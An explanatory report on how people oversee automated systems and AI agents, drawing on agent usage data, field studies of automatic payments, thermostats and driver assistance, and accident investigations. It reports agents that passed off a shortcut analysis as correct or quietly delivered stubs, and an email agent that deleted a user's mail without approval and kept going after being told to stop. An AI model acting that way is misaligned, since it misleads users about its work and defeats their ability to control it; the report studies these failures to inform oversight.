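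In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and at first passed as correct. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed how the agent had reached its answer.

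A household could have the same problem if its assistant paid each bill by copying the previous month's amount. Checking the payment against the invoice would reveal no error until the price changed.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

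The lead researcher had a quick test for some errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Because he knows how flies walk, he can check this at a glance, although the graph would not reveal a shift of one frame. A usage record would not show that he had made this check, and it would show the session with the single fly as an uninterrupted success.

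The team also debated how much of the method to specify in advance. A short prompt left more decisions to the agent, while a long one took more work to write and risked revealing the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Detailed instructions are easier to justify for a recurring task, because a person writes them once and the agent can reuse them each time.

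Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent. Their cases do not test this, because the team's job was to look for errors, so it probably checked far more thoroughly than most users would. A few cases from one laboratory also cannot show how common such errors are.

### Scheduled and always-on agents

In most of these records, someone had just asked an agent to do something. There is little evidence about how people check agents that run on a schedule or stay on all the time, which are the closest match to an assistant that pays bills every Friday.

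Anthropic's February analysis also covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude scored each action for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. The groups of actions with the highest autonomy included routine system checks (autonomy 8.0, risk 1.1), meeting reminders (7.6 and 1.7) and watching email for urgent messages (7.5 and 1.7). One would expect people to leave simple, low-stakes tasks like these unchecked. But the scores are a model's estimates, and records of single actions cannot show whether anyone later looked at the results.

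Another figure from the same analysis seems to contradict that expectation. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Simple tasks also differ in whether they recur. Someone who asks for a one-line edit is usually there to see it, but nobody needs to be present for a weekly payment, which is just as simple. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

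OpenClaw, the personal agent that some of the students and users in earlier studies had tried, can work without a new request in two ways. A "heartbeat" wakes it at fixed intervals to check for things to do, and a scheduled job runs at a set time, such as a news briefing at seven every morning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that both features were faulty in its experiments and that scheduled tasks often failed to start, though an update fixed some of the problems. A user would soon notice if a morning briefing didn't arrive. But if a scheduled search for urgent emails never ran, the user would see the same thing as on a day without urgent emails.

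*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from early 2026, the largest collection of users' own accounts. Some users kept giving the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Others had learned that the agent could finish a run without completing the work. One wrote that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", and some users went back to checking results themselves. Another user discovered that they were paying for 48 heartbeats a day, one every half-hour, that only checked whether anything was scheduled.

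Fewer than 3 per cent of the posts were mainly about approving the agent's actions or stepping in. These users may have given oversight little attention, or checking may simply give people little to write about.

The best records of agents that run without a person starting them come from coding. *GHAgentCI* (2026) collected the histories of automated workflows in software projects, where an agent may start when somebody reports a bug or at a scheduled time. Across 9,265 workflows, the most common tasks were reviewing code (38.4 per cent) and sorting incoming reports (34.4 per cent). Only 5.7 per cent involved writing new code. Of the workflows that a report or comment could start, 85 per cent restricted who could start them. These restrictions limit what can go wrong, but they don't show whether anybody checks the agent's work.

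Records of office work are no more informative on this point. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions with an agent meant mainly for work other than programming. A third involved business processes, such as reconciling spreadsheets, and 3.8 per cent involved personal assistance. The published figures sort sessions by kind of work, but do not separate scheduled tasks from other requests or report how often people intervened.

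Programmers can run tests, compare versions and undo most changes, so their habits may not carry over to other work. Anthropic expects that people may be slower to stop approving each step where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Household bills take little expertise to check, but an agent can keep paying them without anyone looking at them.

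## Field studies of automatic payments, heating controls and driver assistance

People have used automatic payments, learning thermostats and driver-assistance systems for much longer than AI agents, so researchers can follow what people do with them over weeks or years, with their own money, homes and journeys at stake. Cameras in the driving trials recorded where people looked. Economists couldn't observe attention directly in the payment studies, so they inferred it from what people bought, used or cancelled.

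### Electricity bills that nobody has to open

American utilities began to offer automatic bill payment around 2005, according to Duke Today (2015). Customers authorise the company to debit a bank account every month, and no longer have to look at the bill to pay it. In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, Sexton (2015) asked whether these customers then use more electricity. He reasoned that people who stop inspecting their bills come to think electricity is cheaper than it is.

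Sexton studied billing records from 1994 to 2010 at Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. Households on automatic payment used up to 6 per cent more electricity than other households, and businesses on automatic payment used 8 per cent more, according to ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill*. For a household that spends $120 a month, 6 per cent is about $86 a year. Sexton calculated that if customers across the country behaved this way, they would use an extra 15.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to the consumption of 1.5 million typical American homes.

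The system almost always took the right amount on the right day. The extra cost came from what people did once they no longer saw the price.

Records that begin years before the automatic payment programme make it possible to compare the same customer's electricity use before and after signing up. This is better evidence than a comparison between customers who signed up and those who didn't, because people who sign up may have larger houses or higher incomes. The before-and-after comparison accounts for anything about the customer that stays constant, but not for changes that happen around the time of signing up. For example, a couple with a new baby may sign up to save time and also start running the washing machine every day. The records also don't show who kept reading the bills, so inattention could explain the figures, but Sexton didn't observe it.

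His proposed remedy, "one-click" payment, would also be a good test of whether inattention is the cause. Customers would have to open an email, visit a website or read a text message at least once a month before the payment went through. If a utility randomly assigned customers to this arrangement and their use fell, the case for inattention would be much stronger.

### Tolls that drivers don't notice

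An electronic toll system deducts the charge from an account as the car drives through. In *E-ZTax*, Finkelstein (2009) studied American toll roads, bridges and tunnels that adopted such systems, and estimated that once electronic collection was established, tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would have been without it.

Her explanation is that drivers stop noticing what they pay, which makes it easier for the authorities to charge more. In May 2007 she surveyed 214 people at an open-air antiques show in Brimfield, Massachusetts, which she chose because many visitors would have come by toll road. Drivers were substantially less aware of tolls they paid electronically. The survey alone is weak support, since people who don't care much about a toll may be more willing to get an electronic tag.

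After electronic collection began, driving also responded less to changes in the toll, and toll increases depended less on the electoral calendar. Officials have a reason not to raise a visible charge shortly before an election, but that reason weakens if voters won't notice the increase. Shorter queues might have made the roads more attractive, which could explain both the higher tolls and drivers' weaker response to them, but it is difficult to see why shorter queues would change the timing of toll increases around elections. Finkelstein considered several such alternatives and concluded that they were unlikely to explain her findings.

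The checking formula treats the loss from an unnoticed failure as fixed. On the toll roads, the loss grew because drivers had stopped looking at the tolls, which let the operators gain by raising them. A household that works out how often to check its assistant could likewise need to check more often a year later, if its suppliers have raised prices because it wasn't looking.

### Subscriptions that outlast the wish for them

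Some automatic payments continue to charge the correct amount long after the customer has stopped wanting what they pay for. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) looked for such payments in a large payment-card network's records for ten subscription services. They focused on what happens when a customer's card is replaced, for instance because it has expired. The service stops receiving money and has to ask for new card details, so the customer must decide whether to continue.

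About 2 per cent of subscribers cancelled in a typical month, but at least 8 per cent did in months when a card was replaced, according to *Netflix and bill* (Harford, 2023), which cites an earlier version of the study. This is a good comparison because a card's expiry date has little to do with how much its owner enjoys a streaming service.

A subscription lasts 50 months on average if 2 per cent of subscribers leave each month, and 12.5 months if 8 per cent leave. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because those who leave in the month their payment card is replaced include people who lost interest long before. Using two simplified models of customer behaviour, Einav and colleagues estimated that, for a given number of initial subscribers, failure to cancel roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. In the 2023 version of their paper, the increase ranged from 14 per cent to over 200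 per cent, depending on the service.

The forced decision seems to have had only a one-time effect. *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, follows customers whose cards were replaced a year after they subscribed. The share who still subscribed dropped at that point, then continued to fall along its earlier trend, to around 35 per cent after two years. There is no sign that customers reviewed the subscription more often afterwards.

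It is less certain that these people had forgotten. In his discussion of the paper, Strulov-Shlain praised the design but pointed out that customers may stay either because they aren't paying attention or because cancelling takes effort. Someone who remembers a gym membership but dreads the phone call needed to end it can also let it lapse when the card expires. Entering a new card number takes effort too, so a few people may have dropped services they would otherwise have kept. Einav and colleagues built one of their models on inattention and the other on switching costs, and both predict a jump in cancellations. The study therefore measures inertia well but doesn't show how much of it is inattention. Reminders would help customers who forgot, while those who remembered would benefit from an easier way to cancel.

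The checking formula gives an interval of about three months for a €10-a-month subscription that has a 2 per cent chance each month of becoming unwanted, if each check costs €1. Bank cards usually last for years, much longer than that interval.

### A thermostat that learns

People delegate more to a learning thermostat than to a direct debit, because the thermostat also infers their preferences. The best-known example, the Nest, uses sensors and machine learning to set a heating and cooling schedule. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks.

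People liked the Nest thermostat overall, but found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. It could detect what people did but not their reasons, and people had trouble understanding how it worked. If someone with a cold turned up the heating for two evenings, for example, the thermostat could treat this as a lasting preference for warm evenings. Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark an action as an exception, so that the system would not learn from it.

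A later paper, *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), compared how people used the Nest and conventional thermostats. The Nest changed how people controlled their heating and cooling, but only for a while, and they missed some of the energy savings it made possible. After an early period of interest, people left it alone, and most of what they then overlooked was wasted energy.

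This kind of waste is easy to miss because it causes no discomfort. Somebody will complain and change the setting if the bedroom is cold at seven in the morning, but nobody notices that the living room is warm all day while everyone is out. The waste adds to the energy bill, where it is hard to separate from the effects of the weather and the tariff, and a household that pays automatically may not open the bill. In this way, two automatic systems that are harmless separately can each remove a check on the other.

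Interviews with 23 people can't establish how common this is or how much energy it wastes. Early buyers of a learning thermostat were probably more interested in such devices than most people, which would make it more telling that their interest faded.

### A month with a car that steers

Unlike automatic payments and heating controls, driver assistance can fail within seconds and hurt someone. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car in front, with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary.

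For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 drivers around Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers were from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After about 90 minutes of training, people drove the car as if it were their own and used its partial automation, Pilot Assist, whenever they liked. Analysts coded video of the drivers for activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

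Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The percentages below show how much of their motorway driving time people spent on such activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Group's total hours with Pilot Assist |
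|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove by hand. By the second half of the month they were more distracted with it than without it, and the share of time they spent distracted while using it had more than tripled. Group A also drove with both hands off the wheel more, up from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time, although the system required hands on the wheel. Group B almost never took both hands off.

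The last column of the table is a reason for caution. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and were distracted for about nine of them. In the first fortnight they had been distracted for about eleven minutes out of 144. A few long meals at the wheel could account for most of the apparent increase. The rise in this group was statistically significant, but the odds of distraction could plausibly have risen by as little as 20 per cent or as much as sixteenfold. In group A, the rise in all distracting activities combined could be due to chance, though the rise in eating, grooming and similar tasks was significant.

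Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had already analysed an earlier version of Group A's data in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, so Group A isn't new evidence either. IIHS based its statement that the likelihood of disengagement with Pilot Assist had more than doubled by the end of the trial on that analysis. Group B is the only new group that repeats the pattern.

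Drivers in group C seem to contradict it, since they were distracted about a third of the time from the start. But they also used the system far more, averaging two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, compared with ten to fifteen minutes for drivers in groups A and B. If people relax after an hour or so of good performance, group C could have changed fully in the first few days, and a two-week average would hide it. In the journal version, Reagan and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that drivers may become distracted sooner if they drive a lot on roads where the system works well.

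Other possible reasons are that the researchers recruited group C for its motorway driving, that its training emphasised the benefits of the system, and that its members drove with different software. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. They also cite another team's finding that drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation after six weeks of practice, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that people relax.

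The drivers who kept using Pilot Assist may have been those who trusted it most. Across the three groups, time with Pilot Assist fell from 22 hours in the first fortnight to 9.5 in the second, and Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried it cautiously and then gave it up. Part of the increase could therefore come from cautious drivers dropping out of the data. The same problem affects Anthropic's curve for experienced users of auto-approve.

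The distraction does not necessarily make driving more dangerous, because a car that holds its lane gives a distracted driver some protection. Twenty-nine drivers are far too few to show how often a lapse in attention leads to a crash like the one in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In studies of BMW and Nissan cars, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking already prevents.

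### Drivers learn the reminder

Most cars with partial automation give attention reminders, which are alerts that tell a driver who seems inattentive to respond. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 drivers who had never used partial automation adapted to these reminders. Each driver had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month.

At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

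| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the month, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts escalated. Around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They put a hand back on the wheel as quickly as before, in a little under three seconds, but took it off about a second sooner after the alert stopped.

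When an attention reminder measures wheel movement, drivers learn to move the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described drivers trained by the system to think attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024)). In 126 cases drivers stopped the alert with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand.

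Drivers also received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles, and roughly half were unnecessary because the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Some reminders briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked towards the road 77 per cent of the time before a first reminder, but only 56 per cent of the time while it was showing, largely because they looked at the central display where the message appeared.

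The reminders still helped somewhat, as long lapses became rarer and the driver who accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts began responding faster. People might have looked away for much longer without reminders, but the trial had no reminder-free group for comparison. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour mainly within ten seconds of an alert, so their figures don't show how attentive people were over a whole journey. Many short lapses may be safer or more dangerous than a few long ones.

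The way a car handles steering may also affect how willing drivers are to step in. Drivers used to systems that switch off when they try to steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The two groups drove different cars, and people may choose a car that suits how they like to drive, so the steering design may not be the cause.

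### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would avoid a crash if reminders kept their eyes on the road. The researchers told 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car on a test track for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

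Thirty people received only brief instructions and no attention reminders. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and eleven looked away for more than eight. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody hit anything.

In the second experiment, 16 people read a manual that stressed their responsibility, and a warning appeared whenever they looked away too long. This time, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But the car no longer braked for the obstacle, a garbage bag, and five people drove into it. All five had kept their eyes on the path ahead for the last five seconds before they hit it.

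In the third experiment, the researchers trained 60 people about a week beforehand and told them that the car would not react to certain obstacles. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed, and the explicit training was barely more effective than the manual. Across the two experiments in which a crash was possible, 21 of 76 people crashed, or 28 per cent.

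The drivers who crashed in the second experiment did not believe they had to act. On average, they rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, while those who avoided the bag rated theirs at 3.5. One who crashed had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Participants gave these ratings after the event, so those who had done nothing may well have reported trusting the car to explain why. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) analysed the 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

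As in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, experiencing one kind of failure did not prepare everyone for another. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 people did nothing. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

A test track also makes it easier to do nothing. Two test leaders rode in the car, one as a backup driver, and some participants said hitting the target probably wouldn't be dangerous in a controlled test. Nobody in the experiments encountered the obstacle while driving manually, so it is unknown how many would have hit it anyway with three seconds to react.

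In a simulator study with 34 participants, *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025) found that people with higher trust looked more at displays inside the car. Looking at the displays was not necessarily neglect, because the study simulated a higher level of automation, at which drivers may look away until the system asks them to take over.

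### Which of these an AI agent resembles

An agent that runs a recurring task is like an automatic payment in that nobody is present when it acts, no alarm sounds, and an error can repeat for months. The household also has days to think about a suspicious payment, while the driver had three seconds, so the crash rate on the test track is a poor guide to how many wrong invoices people would let through. Driving is a closer comparison for a coding agent that is about to delete a folder while its user half watches.

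An agent's errors are more like those of the car or the thermostat than those of a direct debit. With a direct debit, the customer only has to check whether the price is still acceptable and the service still wanted. An agent can also misjudge what to pay, so a household that delegates its bills to one may stop noticing both what things cost, as Sexton's customers apparently did, and when the agent pays the wrong person. Someone who does see an odd supplier in the weekly summary may assume, like the drivers who hit the garbage bag, that the system has already dealt with it.

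Permission prompts, like attention reminders, require a small movement that people can make without thinking, and they appear so often when nothing is wrong that people learn to make it quickly. When a bank card is replaced, by contrast, the payment stops unless the customer does something. A household could similarly give its assistant authority to pay each supplier for a year, and that authority would lapse unless somebody renewed it. This would suit magazines and gyms better than electricity, because a forgotten renewal could leave the house without power. None of these studies tried this with an AI agent.

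Another solution is to make the system good enough that its user needn't supervise it. IIHS (2026) reported in July that Waymo's driverless cars, whose passengers have no duty to watch the road, had crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers. There is little comparable evidence that partial automation, which leaves that duty with the driver, reduces crashes. Driverless taxis and privately owned cars run on different roads, so comparing the two findings doesn't measure the value of removing the supervisor. The Waymo result does show that a safe system need not depend on an attentive passenger.

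As tolls suggest, if suppliers discover that an agent will pay an invoice 3 per cent above last year's without asking anyone, they have a reason to charge the higher amount. Better technology alone would not remove this problem. Unlike a toll tag, an agent could compare every invoice with the previous ones and report the increase, but the household would then rely on it for the check as well as the payment.

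## Accident reports and failures that nobody was watching for

Most lapses of attention in the field studies had no recorded consequences. Accident investigators work backwards from the harm, so they can often establish when a system began to fail, what the people nearby could have noticed, and what they did instead.

### A cruise ship that lost its position

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

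An autopilot was steering the ship from Bermuda to Boston along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. The crew had normally steered the ship this way during its three years in service, and the navigator had found all the equipment in perfect order before departure. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Investigators could not determine why, but the cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where somebody could have tripped over it.

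Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known point. This method does not account for wind and current, and a steady wind was pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen, but it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark.

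The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both were calculated from the same speed and heading, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

The officers had reason to rely on this alarm. They had seen the GPS signal deteriorate before, usually for a few minutes, and each time the map jumped about on the radar screen and the alarm usually went off. They had therefore learned to expect GPS trouble to be obvious. Like the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, they then encountered a different kind of failure from the one they expected.

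The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. The chart room had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The ship drifted by about half a mile an hour on average, so the two systems would have differed by about two miles after one four-hour watch. The navigator expected a difference of no more than a mile near Bermuda.

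Two officers testified that they had compared the systems from time to time. The chief officer remembered a difference of only about a mile at five and six o'clock on the last evening, when the ship must have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that nobody had deliberately compared the systems. People's accounts of their own checking seem to be no more reliable after an accident than in a survey.

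There were other signs in the last few hours. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, but glare on the water kept him from seeing it, and the display showed the ship on course. His successor never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in those lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He did nothing about either report. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. The master visited the bridge several times that evening and each time looked at the same map and plotted positions.

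The error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, according to the NTSB. The agency blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on signs of the error, the company's training, and the design of the equipment. The autopilot's manual already contained a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

### A test car on a familiar route

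On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system did all the driving on set routes, while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

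Those numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they look. An operator was there to take over, so a completed run does not show that the system could have finished it alone. Even 73 runs without trouble would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of one run in 25.

Uber had also removed some safeguards. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. Uber had not designed its system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although operators often encountered them and trained for them with motorised dummies.

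The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take over. The alert therefore sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

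The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same street. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

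She had still responded to an alert nineteen minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. But her job was to notice dangers that the system missed, and these came with no useful alert.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but her supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. Managers who assume that an operator is watching and seldom check are also practising a kind of set-and-forget delegation.

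After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them.

### An email agent that had passed its test

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a much smaller accident in posts on X. For weeks she had used OpenClaw on a test inbox, where it suggested which messages to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then gave it the same job on her real inbox.

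The real inbox was far larger and held more text than the agent could keep in view at once. When that happens, an agent replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval, and the agent began deleting her mail. She told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to its computer to shut it down.

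The explanation is Yue's own diagnosis, which carries less weight than an official investigation with access to recorded data. But if it is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. A household has the same problem if it tests its assistant on three utility bills and then gives it every invoice from a house renovation.

### What the three cases have in common

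The cases suggest a pattern in which a system has a good record under one set of conditions, the conditions change without anyone noticing, and no signal reveals the failure. The Royal Majesty case fits this pattern closely, because the signs that existed were easy to miss or explain away and the alarm the officers trusted could not sound.

The other two cases fit only partly. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, and it had removed the second operator and turned off the Volvo's own automatic braking. Yue switched inboxes deliberately and could see her mail disappearing, but she could not stop it from where she was, so she lacked the power to intervene that oversight requires. She had overlooked that the size of the inbox mattered.

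In all three cases, though, the good record came from conditions that had not tested the relevant weakness. The safeguards were also less independent than they seemed. The ship's alarm compared two estimates from the same instruments, and Yue's instruction was part of the conversation that the agent shortened. The operator in Tempe was separate from the car's software, but she had little reason to look up because the car nearly always drove well.

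A household would have the same problem if its assistant checked each payment against its own list of suppliers, because a forged account number on that list would pass every time.

### The dispute over "complacency"

The NTSB attributed the Tempe crash partly to Uber's failure to deal with "automation complacency", and cited the grounding of the Royal Majesty as another example of such complacency. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and human error, has objected to this kind of explanation in two papers, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (with David Woods, 2002) and *Human Factors and Folk Models* (with Erik Hollnagel, 2004).

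Dekker and Hollnagel regard complacency as a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. People tend to define it by another broad term, such as overconfidence, which is no easier to observe. The report on the Tempe crash quotes a definition that begins with "self-satisfaction that can result in non-vigilance". The explanation is also hard to refute, because any missed warning can count as evidence for it, and it can be applied too readily to very different accidents. An investigator who knows the outcome also knows which signal mattered, and can always say that the crew should have paid more attention to it.

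Lützhöft and Dekker's *On Your Watch* (2002) reconstructs the Royal Majesty's voyage from the crew's point of view. It argues that automation creates new ways for things to go wrong and delays the discovery of errors.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three concepts in the title as scientific and measurable through behaviour, physiological signs and ratings. They also argued that these states are distinct from performance, since someone with a poor grasp of a situation may still get a good result.

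Laboratory research on complacency can meet much the same standard. For instance, Metzger and Parasuraman's evidence of poor monitoring included how much air traffic controllers looked at the radar. Moray and Inagaki pointed out that researchers also need to define how much looking is enough.

The Tempe crash comes close to meeting these requirements. A camera recorded where the operator looked, and Uber had told her long before the crash to watch the road, so it is fair to say, even without hindsight, that she monitored too little. It is less certain that the car's good record was the reason. She may have been bored or in the habit of watching television at work, and drivers in the Pilot Assist trial also did distracting things while driving by hand. Recordings from her earlier shifts would have been better evidence, because they could have shown whether she looked away more as uneventful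 runs accumulated.

Complacency explains what happened on the Royal Majesty less well. The officers plotted the hourly fixes that the master required. The company's written rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes, but not a comparison between GPS and Loran-C. For most of the voyage, the officers' main mistake was checking against the wrong source, much like the programmers who kept running a test that could not expose the defect. Complacency also does not explain why the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen. Dekker's objection matters in practice here because a shipping company can add a comparison of two instruments to a checklist but can do little with an instruction to be less complacent.

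Still, the objection does not make the concept of complacency useless. Researchers made predictions that could have turned out wrong, and their experiments showed that people missed more failures when they had other tasks. An accident report starts from a failure that people are already known to have missed, so it is poor evidence for whether complacency exists but more useful for finding out which checks were missing.

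### The runs that nobody reports

Accident reports leave out the occasions when nobody was watching and nothing went wrong, so they can't be used on their own to work out how much riskier it is to leave a system unchecked. Suppose that 18 of 20 reports involve someone who had stopped checking. If people leave automated systems unchecked 90 per cent of the time, 18 in 20 is what we would expect if checking made no difference. If they leave them unchecked half of the time, the same 20 reports would suggest that unchecked runs are nine times as risky.

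A researcher would need to know how people behaved on uneventful runs. Uber had recordings of this from its cars but seldom looked at them. The Royal Majesty's owner, Majesty Cruise Line, did not require officers to write down their GPS or Loran-C readings, so probably no one could work out how often they had skipped comparing the two on earlier voyages and still reached Boston safely.

Some failures also end before they do any harm. If a crew member had noticed the loose cable in mid-ocean and reconnected it, the ship could have resumed its route and nobody would have held an inquiry. An undetected error in a household's payments is even less likely to lead to a report. Yue's accident became public because she chose to write about it, and her profession probably made people more interested in it.

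Even so, a single case can disprove a general claim. The Royal Majesty accident makes it hard to argue that four qualified officers with working instruments will always notice an error of 17 miles.

### A catalogue of failures with AI agents

Mittal and colleagues built a taxonomy of delegation failures from Reddit posts to get beyond a few well-known cases. They defined a delegation failure as an agent carrying out a task differently from how the user expected. They excluded outages and tasks the agent wasn't capable of, so the taxonomy covers only part of what can go wrong.

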